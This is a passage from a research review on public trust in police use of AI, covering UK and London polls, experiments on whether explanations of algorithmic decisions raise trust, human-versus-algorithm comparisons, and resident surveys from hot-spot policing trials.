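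But CENTRIC asked these people to predict their reactions to a few words, rather than showing them an explanation and then measuring their trust. Some may have imagined an explanation as a page of code, and others as a sentence from a constable. People who already trusted the police may have given explanations a low rating because they felt no need for one, which would not mean that explanations fail. CENTRIC also combined explainability and justification in one question, although a resident might accept a clear account of how a burglary model works and still see no good reason to use it. Hardly anyone dislikes the word "accountability", but in practice it might mean a committee that residents never hear of.

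The survey cannot support CENTRIC's conclusion that explanation and justification are not enough to build trust. Testing that would require experiments that give an explanation to a random subset of people. The measures also depend on one another. The judges in The Hague could not properly assess SyRI because the government would not explain the model to them, and a monitoring body in Britain would have the same problem if police did not explain their models. CENTRIC also has a professional interest in the answer, because it develops accountability guidance for police and is helping to build the registry.

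### Londoners oppose AI but like its uses

Public First polled 1,041 adults in London in June 2026 for the Police Foundation, a think tank. Almost every specific police use of AI that the pollsters described won the support of 60% or more, although the answers about police using AI in general seem at first to contradict CENTRIC. Only 33% supported police use of AI in general and 40% opposed it, according to Public First's *The Police Foundation Polling Headlines* (2026). Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 52% were opposed.

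The exceptions were predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff, none of which had majority support. More young people opposed predicting individual offending than supported it (38% to 35%). However, a poll of this size would include perhaps 100 to 150 people that age, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Among all respondents, 56% wanted police to use AI only to assist officers, with people making the important decisions, and 6% wanted to ban it entirely.

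Support depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?*, the uses that did well included identifying repeat offenders and predicting where the police will need resources. But the Pasco sheriff's list identified repeat offenders in order to predict who would offend again. A pollster could accurately describe it as doing either, and on this evidence it might win a majority under the first description but not the second.

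The Police Foundation believes people are wary of AI in the abstract and become more comfortable once they understand what police do with it. That is plausible, since participants in its three focus groups, 36 people in total, accepted number-plate cameras and drones more readily than AI because they knew them better. However, the poll's specific questions also named a benefit and left out the drawbacks. People who supported predicting where the police will need resources were not told how often the predictions are wrong or who will get stopped because of them. In another question, 64% wanted police to use more AI if it helped them process information faster, but the alternative was to process it more slowly, which few people would want for its own sake. The foundation published the poll in support of a speech in which Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, argued for more investment in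 technology.

CENTRIC's results suggest that detail does not always raise support. Of the 32 uses of AI it described, the most widely accepted was finding people who sexually exploit children, at 62.4%, barely more than AI in general. Only 27.4% accepted an AI that answers emergency calls, a use the Home Office says it does not currently support. Many of the scenarios included consequences, such as officers stopping and searching a passer-by flagged by smart glasses, or police keeping people away from a protest because of their social media posts. Concrete questions therefore seem to raise support when the details are mostly benefits, and to lower it when they include what happens to the people the software selects.

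The difference between 61.3% support across the UK and 33% in London is too large to be due to chance. Londoners may differ from the rest of the country, opinion may have changed in a year, or the two questions may have led people to think of different things. Neither figure is a reliable measure of British opinion until someone asks both groups the same question.

The focus groups also complicate CENTRIC's finding about explanations. Participants wanted police to show how the technology works, and the Police Foundation concluded that the technology's legitimacy will depend partly on whether police can explain it. They also asked for safeguards, an accountable human and proof that the technology was useful. Participants seem to have wanted both explanations and oversight, whereas CENTRIC had people rate each separately.

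### Hardly anyone asked about the next street

Neither survey included a question about whether it is fair for police to use AI in one district and not another. The London question about predicting where police will need resources is the closest to a patrol forecast. The apparent support for this use suggests that people accept the principle of sending officers where a model predicts they will be needed, but it doesn't show whether they would still accept it if their own street were selected or left out.

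Three of CENTRIC's scenarios involve places. In one, sensors at a demonstration detect where violence may break out and automatically direct police there. Only 45.2% of respondents expected strong independent oversight of this system, the second-lowest share among the 32 scenarios. The lowest was for an AI that orders uniforms. People may see little wrong with sending police to where trouble is starting. But a demonstration is over in a day and anyone who dislikes the attention can go home, while a family cannot avoid it that way if their road stays on the crime map for months.

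The other two scenarios describe a robot officer patrolling the respondent's neighbourhood and high-crime areas, and driverless police cars that look for suspicious activity. CENTRIC gives patrol robots as an example of a high-risk use with low public acceptance. People probably disliked the robot more than the choice of area, so their answers are little evidence of how they view ordinary officers following a forecast.

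In London, 43% of respondents thought the police had too little power and 32% too much, but among ethnic minority Londoners, 32% said too little and 39% too much. A map that sends more officers to districts with many minority residents could therefore meet more resistance there than citywide polls suggest. This is a guess, because people can want both more patrols and limits on what officers may do. In Chicago, Black and Latino residents were more likely than white residents to want gunshot sensors. London focus group participants also complained that the police responded inconsistently to shoplifting, phone theft and local disorder and had almost given up on such crimes, so they might resent being left off the map more than being on it.

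A survey could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a model had chosen their street for extra patrols, tell the other half that it had chosen the next street, and ask both whether the decision was fair. They could also compare people who already live in heavily patrolled areas with everyone else. If 5% of the population lives on streets that the map selects, a sample the size of CENTRIC's would include about 500 of these residents, enough for a useful estimate, compared with about 50 in the London poll.

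Better evidence may eventually come from another part of UKRI's £50 million programme, which will develop three new measures of public confidence in the police by 2027 and try them in at least four areas to see how police activity affects local trust. If one of those areas also tests the crime map, researchers could compare trust on the streets the map selects with trust on similar streets nearby.

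## Experiments on whether explanations raise trust

Respondents to CENTRIC's British survey ranked explanations last among five measures that might make them trust police AI, but they were guessing how they would react, whereas experiments measure actual reactions. Several experiments have found that explanations raise trust when an agency turns someone down or gives them advice. Explanations made little or no difference when police officers, or participants playing the role of officers, worked with police forecasts.

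### Open code or an understandable reason

Agencies that promise transparency may offer accessibility (open code or data), explainability (an understandable reason) or both. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, varied the two separately in two scenarios. One was the refusal of a visa application, which leaves officials little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, which involves much more judgement.

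Explainability raised trust more than accessibility did. Part of this effect extended to trust in the human official, so a good explanation may improve people's view of the agency as well as its software. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that making an algorithm accessible is not enough to win citizens' trust if nobody explains its decisions.

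Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the experiment in China. Explainability raised trust again, but this time so did accessibility, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the outcome as mixed. The explainability result looks fairly solid for decisions like these because it appeared in two very different political systems. The accessibility result is less certain, and two experiments are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the country, the details of the study or chance.

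Police have a lot of discretion over where to send patrols. If the pattern found in China holds elsewhere, an explanation might matter more to residents of a patrolled street than to visa applicants.

However, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, tested 1,921 people from 20 countries and found no sign that explainability affected trust. They also found that people with a better grasp of statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high. This is only a correlation, but it casts some doubt on the hope that understanding will bring acceptance, because these were the people best equipped to follow an explanation.

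### A police tool that advises the citizen

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises some people not to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two experiments with a mock version. In the first, 717 people went through the steps of reporting a fraud, and all received the same recommendation. Some also read an explanation of how the tool worked, why it made this particular recommendation, or both. Every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice.

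The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions on how a person could get the result they wanted. In an earlier summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) called the effect of adding these instructions "limited but real".

Accounts of the first experiment differ on which explanation worked best. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues reported little difference between the types of explanation, whereas Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that giving specific reasons had a substantial effect and giving information about the procedure had only a small one. It seems safest to conclude that any explanation was better than none.

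Doctoral student Esther Nieuwenhuizen then rewrote the real tool's messages advising people not to file a report, adding specific reasons, for example that the police listed the web shop as trustworthy or that the buyer had not yet waited long enough. Among real users who got the old messages, 72% filed a report anyway, compared with 9.4% of experiment participants who got a specific reason. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of the explanations, because the real users, unlike the participants, believed they had lost money.

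A drop that large would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because an explanation that sounds good can raise trust in a wrong recommendation as easily as in a correct one. Suppose the tool advises 1,000 people not to report, and 50 of them are victims of fraud. If victims are no more persistent than the rest, 36 of them would report at the old rate and about five at the new one. Real victims would probably persist more than others, but the experiments measured only whether people followed the advice, not whether they were right to.

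Residents of a street under extra patrols may not react like the users of this tool. The buyer went to the police for help, and both want to find out whether the shop is a fraud. The buyer can also check the reason, at least when it concerns the number of days since the order. According to research cited in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the answer. A buyer who is not convinced can also file the report anyway. Residents of a patrolled street never asked for a forecast, usually cannot check it, and cannot turn the patrol away.

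### Reasons for a refusal

Like police patrols, daycare places are scarce, so an agency must leave some families out. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) used daycare as one of three scenarios in an experiment with 4,250 people in Germany, alongside university admission and an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre. In the daycare scenario, a mother learns that the city has no bilingual place for her daughter.

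Some participants saw only the refusal. Others read that the city had followed "the applicable regulations", which gave no reason for the refusal. A third version gave the general rule that places depended on the capacity of the centres the mother had chosen. The two fullest versions also applied this rule to her case. One gave the cause, that those centres had no free places. The other gave a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different result. It said that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

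Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. Across all three scenarios, each kind of reason raised the rating by the following number of points compared with no reason at all:

| Reason given | Decision by a human | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
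| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case did best and removed more than half of automated decisions' disadvantage relative to human ones.

The first row is more troubling because an empty phrase made decisions seem fairer. The Dutch researchers similarly suggested that people may trust a government more when they see it try to explain, whatever the explanation contains. An agency could exploit this by writing polite letters that explain nothing. But a specific reason raised perceived fairness about four times as much as the empty phrase for automated decisions, and about twice as much for human ones, so people do seem to respond to content.

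More informative explanations did not always work better. In the university scenario, the general rule raised fairness ratings by 0.17 points, compared with 0.51 for the empty phrase. Perhaps some participants disagreed with the admission criteria once they saw them. A police force that publishes its scoring formula might get the same reaction.

None of the daycare letters mentioned the families who got places. Participants still rated the refusal 1.46 points fairer when they read the cause, which suggests that a reason can help without comparing the family with its neighbours. But participants were judging a stranger's letter. If the mother saw the child next door leave for the bilingual daycare every morning, "no places available" would seem a less complete answer to her.

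Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, tested four styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw the same one repeatedly, differences between the scenarios masked any effect. The researchers doubt that there is a single best way to explain an algorithm's decision. Similarly, residents who all get the same standard letter from the police may hardly care how it is phrased until they see a better one sent to someone else.

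### Officers and the hot-spot map

Explanations had much less effect on trust among serving police officers. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers scenarios involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where the officer should go. Some recommendations came with an explanation, for instance that robbers often flee by motorway, and others came with none. The researchers measured trust on a seven-point scale developed by Grimmelikhuijsen, which covers, among other things, whether people trust the AI to have used the correct information and assessed the situation honestly.

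Officers trusted recommendations 0.38 points more when the advice matched their own professional judgement. Explanations added only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss of trust to a gain of 0.40 points, so a modest benefit is possible. A gain as large as the one from specific reasons in Germany looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. Officers could compare the AI's advice with what they already knew. Residents also know their street well, and many will have made up their minds about the police long before a letter arrives.

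Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, ran the experiment closest to patrol forecasting. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people to choose hot spots for patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read some invented police notes and picked a spot on a map. An AI assistant then recommended a spot, and participants made a final choice. The AI was simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which answers would count as correct.

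Some participants saw only the recommendation. The others also got an explanation in text, pictures or both. The text named the main basis for the prediction, such as past crime data or a nearby forest. It also gave the percentage each major factor contributed, a confidence score and a similar case from police records.

No explanation format improved appropriate trust, which was measured in four ways. The simplest measure was whether participants followed the AI when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. A stricter one also took into account whether they had correctly judged who was better equipped for the task, the AI or themselves. Among lay participants, the format explained less than 1% of the variation in any of the four measures.

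On a scale from −100 to 100, stated trust averaged 61 among the retired officers who saw combined explanations and 41 among the rest. Only 12 officers were spread over the four formats, so one or two very trusting officers could have produced that gap. The combined format did not lead to better decisions. Among the lay participants, the formats made no detectable difference to stated trust, although people found the pictures and the combined version useful. Twelve lay participants said they went along with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow.

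The AI was right in four of the eight rounds, and the police notes pointed to the correct spot in five. Lay participants averaged about three correct choices, so they would have done better by always following the notes. The researchers classed the AI as highly trustworthy in four rounds and less trustworthy in the other four, but it was right in half of each. Even participants who recognised this distinction could not have used it to tell when the AI was right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clear presentation cannot make up for an unreliable forecast, but weaker evidence about the effect of explaining a reliable one.

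Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out the people whom predictive policing affects. They asked participants to decide whether to send a patrol to a hot spot, but not to imagine living there. A resident would want to know what the officers will do and why they are not on the next street, and could learn neither from the percentage that the weather forecast contributed to the prediction.

### When people dispute the goal

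A resident may fully understand a forecast and still object to it. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, argue that this is common in government because many public problems are "wicked", meaning that the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about what counts as a good solution. An explanation shows people how the algorithm reached its answer, but if they disagree about what its goal should be, the added detail may only give them more reasons to object.

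They also argue that most people lack the expertise to judge an explanation, that the experts who write one make disputable choices about what to include, and that explanations go out of date as data and decisions change. The last point applies strongly to patrol maps, since a letter explaining the boxes on Monday's map may be wrong by Friday.

One of their main examples is SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system. They argue that it was possible to explain how SyRI selected people, and that society contested the approach anyway. But the government never gave residents that explanation, and kept the indicators secret even in court, so nobody knows how people in Bloemhof would have reacted to an honest account of why officials were searching their records.

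The experiments give some support to the argument. Explanations worked best where hardly anyone objects to the purpose, such as handing out daycare places or helping fraud victims. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), researchers gave community members an overview of algorithmic crime mapping before asking their views. Some saw uses for it, such as deciding where to buy a house, but most worried about the motives behind it, including over-policing particular areas and targeting them to raise revenue. One participant thought police should look for violence and harassment instead of theft, an objection that a better explanation of how a burglary map works would not answer. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the overview made people more or less sceptical.

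Two comments from retired officers in the hot-spot experiment objected to the whole idea. One called the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong", but this officer was in the group that got no explanation, so the comment is not evidence that explanations fail. The study's title comes from the other comment.

In the Chinese replication, by contrast, transparency had a larger effect in high-discretion cases, such as a suspicion of welfare fraud, where one might expect more disagreement. De Bruijn and colleagues could reply that most people agree with catching fraudsters and object only to certain methods. That would be fair, but it would also narrow their argument, because many residents presumably want fewer burglaries too. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to give the same explanation to supporters and opponents of the goal and compare the effects.

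De Bruijn and colleagues want agencies to keep trying to explain their decisions. They recommend involving the public in decisions and using competing algorithms, among other things. For example, one model could give extra weight to recent burglaries, which puts Alder Street first, and another could count the whole year equally, which puts Birch Street first. Residents could then see that the ranking depended on someone's choice, and argue about that choice.

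### Who gains power from an explanation

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk worries instead that explanations can give citizens more information and still leave them dependent on others. Pamuk starts with counterfactual explanations, which can help people get what they want, for example by telling a visa applicant how much money to have in the bank. But the applicant cannot see the full reasoning or judge whether the requirement makes sense, and so has to take the advice on authority. If a child-protection system told parents what to change to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey.

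Publishing technical details makes citizens depend on experts, because most citizens cannot interpret a model's parameters. Pamuk fears that specialists from private companies would become unaccountable go-betweens who can evaluate a model or obscure it. Experts can also be wrong. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), even experienced participants failed to spot all of an algorithm's mistakes.

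The daycare letters partly test the point about counterfactuals. The counterfactual letter said the mother might have got a place if she had looked further from home, which makes the shortage sound like her fault. Participants rated it about 0.4 points less fair than the letter that stated the cause. But fairness ratings for the two types of explanation did not differ significantly in the other scenarios, so the wording of this letter may have mattered more than the type of explanation. Fairness ratings also can't settle the larger question, because people can be content with an arrangement that gives them no power.

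Relying on experts also seems less worrying when residents can choose them. The groups suing Flint used an analysis by Schwartz's team to get the model reinstated. Residents needed access to the data and a court that could act on the results, but they did not have to understand decision trees. Accessible records may help residents in this way even if most never read them.

Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* reports a related finding from Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral research: public bodies often improve their algorithms when they have to disclose how they use them, which can earn trust indirectly. An experiment that shows people a paragraph and then measures their trust would miss this benefit. It would also miss a danger described in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public AI register. Disclosure that gives people no way to challenge decisions may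 stabilize trust superficially but erode it over time.

Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system in terms the public can understand. They would defend how it distributes benefits and burdens, using standards set through politics. None of the experiments tested this kind of explanation.

### Three letters to Alder Street

In the hypothetical city, Alder Street got the last extra patrol with 10 points (six burglaries, two of them recent), and Birch Street missed out with 9 (seven burglaries, one recent). Suppose the police write to an Alder Street household whose teenage son has already been stopped twice.

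Police could describe the general rule: "We rank blocks by recorded burglaries, with extra weight for recent ones, and patrol the top 50." A family could then dispute the rule, but it would not know where Alder Street or Birch Street ranks. It might well assume that Alder Street is much more dangerous than Birch Street, when only one point separates them.

A letter that gives the cause would probably seem fairer: "Your street had six burglaries in the past year, including two in the last four weeks." The family can partly check this by asking the neighbours. But the letter leaves out Birch Street, which had seven. Both parents might accept the patrols as a response to burglary, then feel misled when they learn the next street had more.

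The police could also use a counterfactual: "With one fewer recent burglary, your street would have scored 7 and would not have been selected." This is correct, but residents can act on it only by no longer reporting burglaries. It also makes the selection sound like a simple fact about Alder Street. It would be equally true to write that Birch Street would have scored higher if the police had counted all burglaries equally, or that with one more car, both streets would have had patrols. Whoever writes the letter chooses which of these explanations the family reads, which is close to what Pamuk fears.

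None of the three letters goes to Birch Street, the other street in the dispute. To explain the difference between the streets, the police would have to give residents of both streets both sets of figures and defend counting a recent burglary three times as much as an old one. They might have a good defence, since burglaries tend to cluster in time. Some Alder Street residents would probably trust the system less after reading that Birch Street had more burglaries, and their distrust would be justified if the police could not support the weighting with evidence.

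## Studies of who decides, who is targeted and what residents report

Residents may care whether an officer or a computer chose their street for patrols, which agency was behind the choice and whether the patrols worked. Researchers have varied all of these in vignette experiments, mostly with people recruited online. Others have surveyed residents of heavily patrolled streets, who are harder to reach but may have seen the police they are judging.

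### An officer or an algorithm

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, asked 642 people in the UK to judge a fictional police officer's decision. In one scenario, a sergeant considered searching some men who looked suspicious. In the other, an inspector considered sending officers to a crime hot spot to do more stops and searches, which would leave fewer officers for other areas. The officer always decided to act, relying on experience in half the versions and on an algorithm in the rest. Participants then read whether the decision had worked.

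Using the algorithm had almost no effect on trust in the sergeant's search, but it greatly reduced trust in the inspector's decision at the hot spot. On a scale where the average participant scored about zero, trust was 0.19 when the inspector's decision was based on experience and −0.41 when it was based on the algorithm. With a gap that size, roughly three quarters of people in the experience group would trust the decision more than the average person in the algorithm group.

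Hobson and colleagues conclude that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants rated the algorithm's decision as less fair in the hot spot case and, by a smaller margin, as fairer in the search case.

The hot-spot scenario closely resembles the Alder Street patrol list, so the result is bad news for police forces that rely on forecasts. The researchers suggest that people may take a decision about a whole neighbourhood more seriously, and that the British public knows enough about bias in stop and search to be open to using an algorithm for it. The experiment tested neither idea. A few months earlier, England had withdrawn exam grades set by an algorithm that marked down almost 40% of results, but any lingering anger should have counted against the algorithm in both scenarios.

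Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no such preference for the officer in the United States. They showed each of 1,598 people one of four decision procedures, applied it to three scenarios and asked how fair it was from 1 to 7, without giving any outcomes. In the policing scenario, the police were deciding whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. The average ratings were:

| Who assesses the case | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement |
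|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, and a human always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, and a human sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm only | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Participants rated a police officer working alone no higher than a machine, although they rated humans above machines in school admissions. The researchers think the policing result may reflect lost trust in American police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd. Participants preferred an algorithm and a human working together, partly because they expected this to be more accurate. But their dislike of fully automated decisions remained when the researchers took expected accuracy into account, so better forecasts alone might not overcome it.

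The two studies also differ in the human's role. Hobson and colleagues asked about an inspector who used an algorithm, and some participants may have thought the inspector was letting software do the job. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's fully automated version, no officer could overrule the computer. Differences between the countries or the samples could also explain the results.

Other studies support keeping a human involved. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments in a national US survey that found more acceptance of algorithms designed to assist human decision-makers. Henning and Langenbach found that Germans rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones in three areas outside policing.

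A police force could respond by having an officer review every forecast. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that this would remove much of the saving in staff time. It also would not guarantee the careful second analysis that their participants had read about. An officer with 50 blocks to approve before a shift might spend a few seconds on each, and residents would not know how carefully the forecasts had been reviewed.

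Participants also gave every version of the police search an average rating above the midpoint, even though it involved searching everyone in an area. They were rating how the police reached the decision, and none of them were searched. Ratings like these are useful for comparing procedures, but they are weak evidence of whether residents would accept the searches.

### A successful patrol and an accurate forecast

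In Hobson and colleagues' experiment, success raised trust about as much when the algorithm made the decision as when the officer did. A successful search turned up items someone could use to commit a crime, and a successful patrol cut crime at the hot spot by 16%. Average trust was 0.23 after a success and −0.23 after a failure. But participants trusted an inspector who followed the algorithm and cut crime no more than one who relied on experience and failed to cut it.

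Participants also thought successful decisions were less biased. That is a questionable way to judge fairness, because finding evidence of a crime does not justify a search that an officer made for a bad reason. It could also mislead residents about a whole programme, since police can publicise a patrol that caught a burglar and not mention the many that found nothing. Participants who read about a single case in which an algorithm succeeded were then more supportive of police algorithms in general than those who read about a single failure (0.22 against −0.03).

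Statistics about accuracy had much less effect in Germany. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, surveyed 2,661 people. About half considered an algorithm that forecasts burglaries, and the rest considered one that predicts skin cancer. Within each group, some people saw examples that detected 5% to 15% of cases, and others saw examples that detected 85% to 95%. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the burglary algorithm was 0.60 with the low detection rates and 0.63 with the high ones.

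People who cared more about security, or who trusted institutions such as the police and courts more, were more supportive. Support rose by about 0.17 to 0.19 between the lowest and highest possible scores for the importance of security, and by about 0.11 to 0.12 between those for trust. Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that this context matters much more than performance.

The comparison is a little unfair, since few people are at either extreme. Two people one standard deviation apart in how much they value security, a fairly ordinary difference, would differ in support by only about 0.03. Raising the detection rate from about 10% to 90% changed support by the same amount, which is still surprisingly little for such a large increase.

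People had some reason not to be impressed by a 90% detection rate. Each person saw only good or only bad detection rates, with nothing to compare them to, and the researchers note that people may not know what counts as good. People also weren't given the hit rate, which they would need to judge the algorithm, because one that marked every street in the city would detect 100% of burglaries and be useless.

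The findings on trust and security are also only correlations, because only the detection rate was randomised. The same underlying attitude may lead people both to like police technology and to say they trust the police. Unease about technology had the strongest correlation with support, which was much lower among uneasy respondents.

People who wanted more openness from government tended to support the burglary algorithm less than other people did, but they supported the skin cancer algorithm just as much. The researchers suggest that people worry more about secrecy when the state can restrict their liberty. If so, opacity is a bigger problem for a patrol map than for a medical test, even if the two use similar software.

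### Readily taking a computer's advice

In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) describe experiments on forecasting political events and whether offenders would commit new crimes. People trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. These results seem to contradict the idea that people are wary of algorithms.

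The results are easier to reconcile if getting advice from an algorithm is treated separately from being subject to decisions based on one. Someone forecasting an election wants the right answer and can ignore the computer's advice, but a resident of Alder Street has to live with the patrols the police decide on. That resident could trust an algorithm's estimate of burglary risk and, without contradiction, object to the police using it to choose streets for more searches.

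Kennedy and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Several features that scholars commonly worry about had little influence on which algorithms people preferred. Like the German result on detection rates, this is a reason to doubt that public opinion will keep bad systems out. A city could buy an inaccurate forecasting tool and face little resistance until something visibly went wrong.

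### The local sheriff and the FBI

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, kept the technology the same and changed the agency using it. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed 4,198 Americans, each of whom read one of eight vignettes. The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, the federal police. It planned to use AI to predict where crime would happen or to review its own cases for officer misconduct. In half the vignettes, the agency lacked the resources and expertise to make full use of the tool. In all eight, critics thought such tools might make errors and invade privacy without reducing crime.

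People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay higher taxes and share their own data for a sheriff's tool. Average support differed less than trust did, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the midpoint of 3.

Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to local officers knowing the community and answering to it more directly. Party politics probably explains part of it, since most American sheriffs identify as Republicans. Republicans and strong Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. An experiment that compared a city's police chief with a state agency might find a smaller or otherwise different gap.

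An agency's admission that it lacked expertise had no detectable effect on trust or support. People may have skimmed past it or assumed that agencies always say they need more money, and some may have given the agency credit for being frank. If people's trust doesn't depend on whether an agency can run a tool properly, it is a poor guide to whether the agency deserves that trust. A local sheriff ran the Pasco County programme, and being local made it easier for deputies to return to the same homes several times a week.

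### Politics and race

Surveys do not consistently show that predictive policing does most damage to trust among racial minorities, though campaigners often argue that it will and the history of policing gives them good reason to expect it. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* (2026) surveyed 952 people online about 13 police uses of AI. Conservatives were more supportive of all 13. Respondents from racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of predictive policing and facial recognition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for politics and other traits. How often someone used AI was the second-best predictor of support.

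Race may still matter. Suppose a young man becomes more critical of police powers after officers repeatedly stop him for no good reason. Those stops may also be why he opposes predictive policing. Comparing him only with people who share his politics would then hide part of the stops' effect. The study also counts all minorities as one group, although their experiences of the police can differ greatly.

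Schiff and colleagues expected Black respondents to be less favourable to predictive policing, but found only modest evidence of this. Support among Black respondents was lower for predictive policing than for using AI to detect misconduct, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.049, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off). There was no clear difference in trust or in willingness to share data or pay taxes. Since only one of the four outcomes was significant, and only narrowly, chance is a plausible explanation.

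Black participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment rated the procedures as fairer than other participants did, apparently in part because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. Their paper also describes an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black.

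These findings may be compatible, because participants in different studies had different alternatives to choose from. Someone who expects police officers to be biased may prefer a camera to an officer but prefer less enforcement to either. Researchers cannot distinguish these two preferences if they ask only whether people support predictive policing.

The evidence on party is also more mixed than the 2026 study suggests. Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. But in Schiff and colleagues' survey, strong Democrats supported predictive policing more than strong Republicans did (2.99 against 2.70), even though Democrats felt much less warmly towards the police. Half of those vignettes featured the FBI, which may have reduced Republicans' support. Opinion may also have changed between 2021 and 2026. A police force would be unwise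 to predict residents' reactions to a patrol map from their district's votes or racial make-up.

### What residents of patrolled streets report

None of these samples came specifically from heavily patrolled places. The best evidence from such places comes from trials of hot-spot policing. Critics have warned that this tactic could frighten residents or make them feel unfairly singled out.

*Citizens' reactions to hot spots policing* (Ratcliffe, Groff and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in Philadelphia. Police commanders chose 81 hot spots using their own knowledge and software that mapped clusters of violent crime. The researchers randomly selected 21 of these as a comparison group. Officers patrolled 20 of the others on foot. In another 20, they tried to solve local problems, for instance by persuading a motel to check guests' identity. In the last 20, they focused on known repeat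 offenders, whom they talked to, questioned in the street or arrested on outstanding warrants.

The researchers posted surveys to about 7,400 addresses before the trial and again afterwards. They asked about crime, disorder, safety, satisfaction with the police and whether officers treated people fairly. None of the tactics produced a statistically significant change on any of the survey's seven scales. Focusing on repeat offenders cut violent crime by 42% compared with the other hot spots, yet residents did not report feeling safer or thinking better of the police.

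This is some reassurance that extra policing need not anger a neighbourhood, but the survey was poorly suited to reaching the people with most reason to object. Only about 9% of the surveys came back each time. In the areas where police focused on repeat offenders, 28% of respondents were men, compared with 46% of the population, and about 12% were aged 18 to 29, compared with roughly a quarter of adults. The survey therefore missed the views of many young men, the people officers are most likely to stop. The repeat offenders themselves were too few to affect the averages, so the results could have been the same even if all of them had felt harassed.

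Some questions were also too broad. Those on the fair treatment scale were about police "in this city", so a resident who thought officers had become ruder on one block might give the same answer as before. With only about 150 to 180 replies per group after the trial, the survey could have missed a modest change.

Earlier studies that Ratcliffe and colleagues review had mixed results. In Jersey City, residents of blocks where police cracked down on prostitution and drugs felt less safe afterwards. In three Californian cities, a crackdown on disorder did not make residents more fearful or change their view of the police, although residents noticed more physical disorder. That programme added only three hours of policing a week. In Kansas City, residents of an area where police seized many more guns supported the extra activity. Residents' reactions seem to depend at least as much on what officers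 do as on how often they are there.

The multicity trial of procedural fairness training supports this, though residents' views on police harassment improved only slightly. On a four-point scale, agreement that police harassed people fell by 0.06 on streets with trained officers and rose by 0.08 on streets where officers had only the standard briefing. More than half the gap therefore came from opinion getting worse on the second group of streets. Ordinary hot-spot policing might do slight harm, but the trial had no streets without project officers for comparison.

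Fairer treatment did not make the streets more dangerous. During the trial, Weisburd and colleagues found 14% fewer recorded crimes on the streets with trained officers than on the others. Those officers also made far fewer arrests, which can itself lower recorded crime. Calls from the public, which depend less on what officers choose to record, fell by 9%, but that could be due to chance. However, the researchers note that the effect on recorded crime was, if anything, larger in Cambridge, where police already made few arrests.

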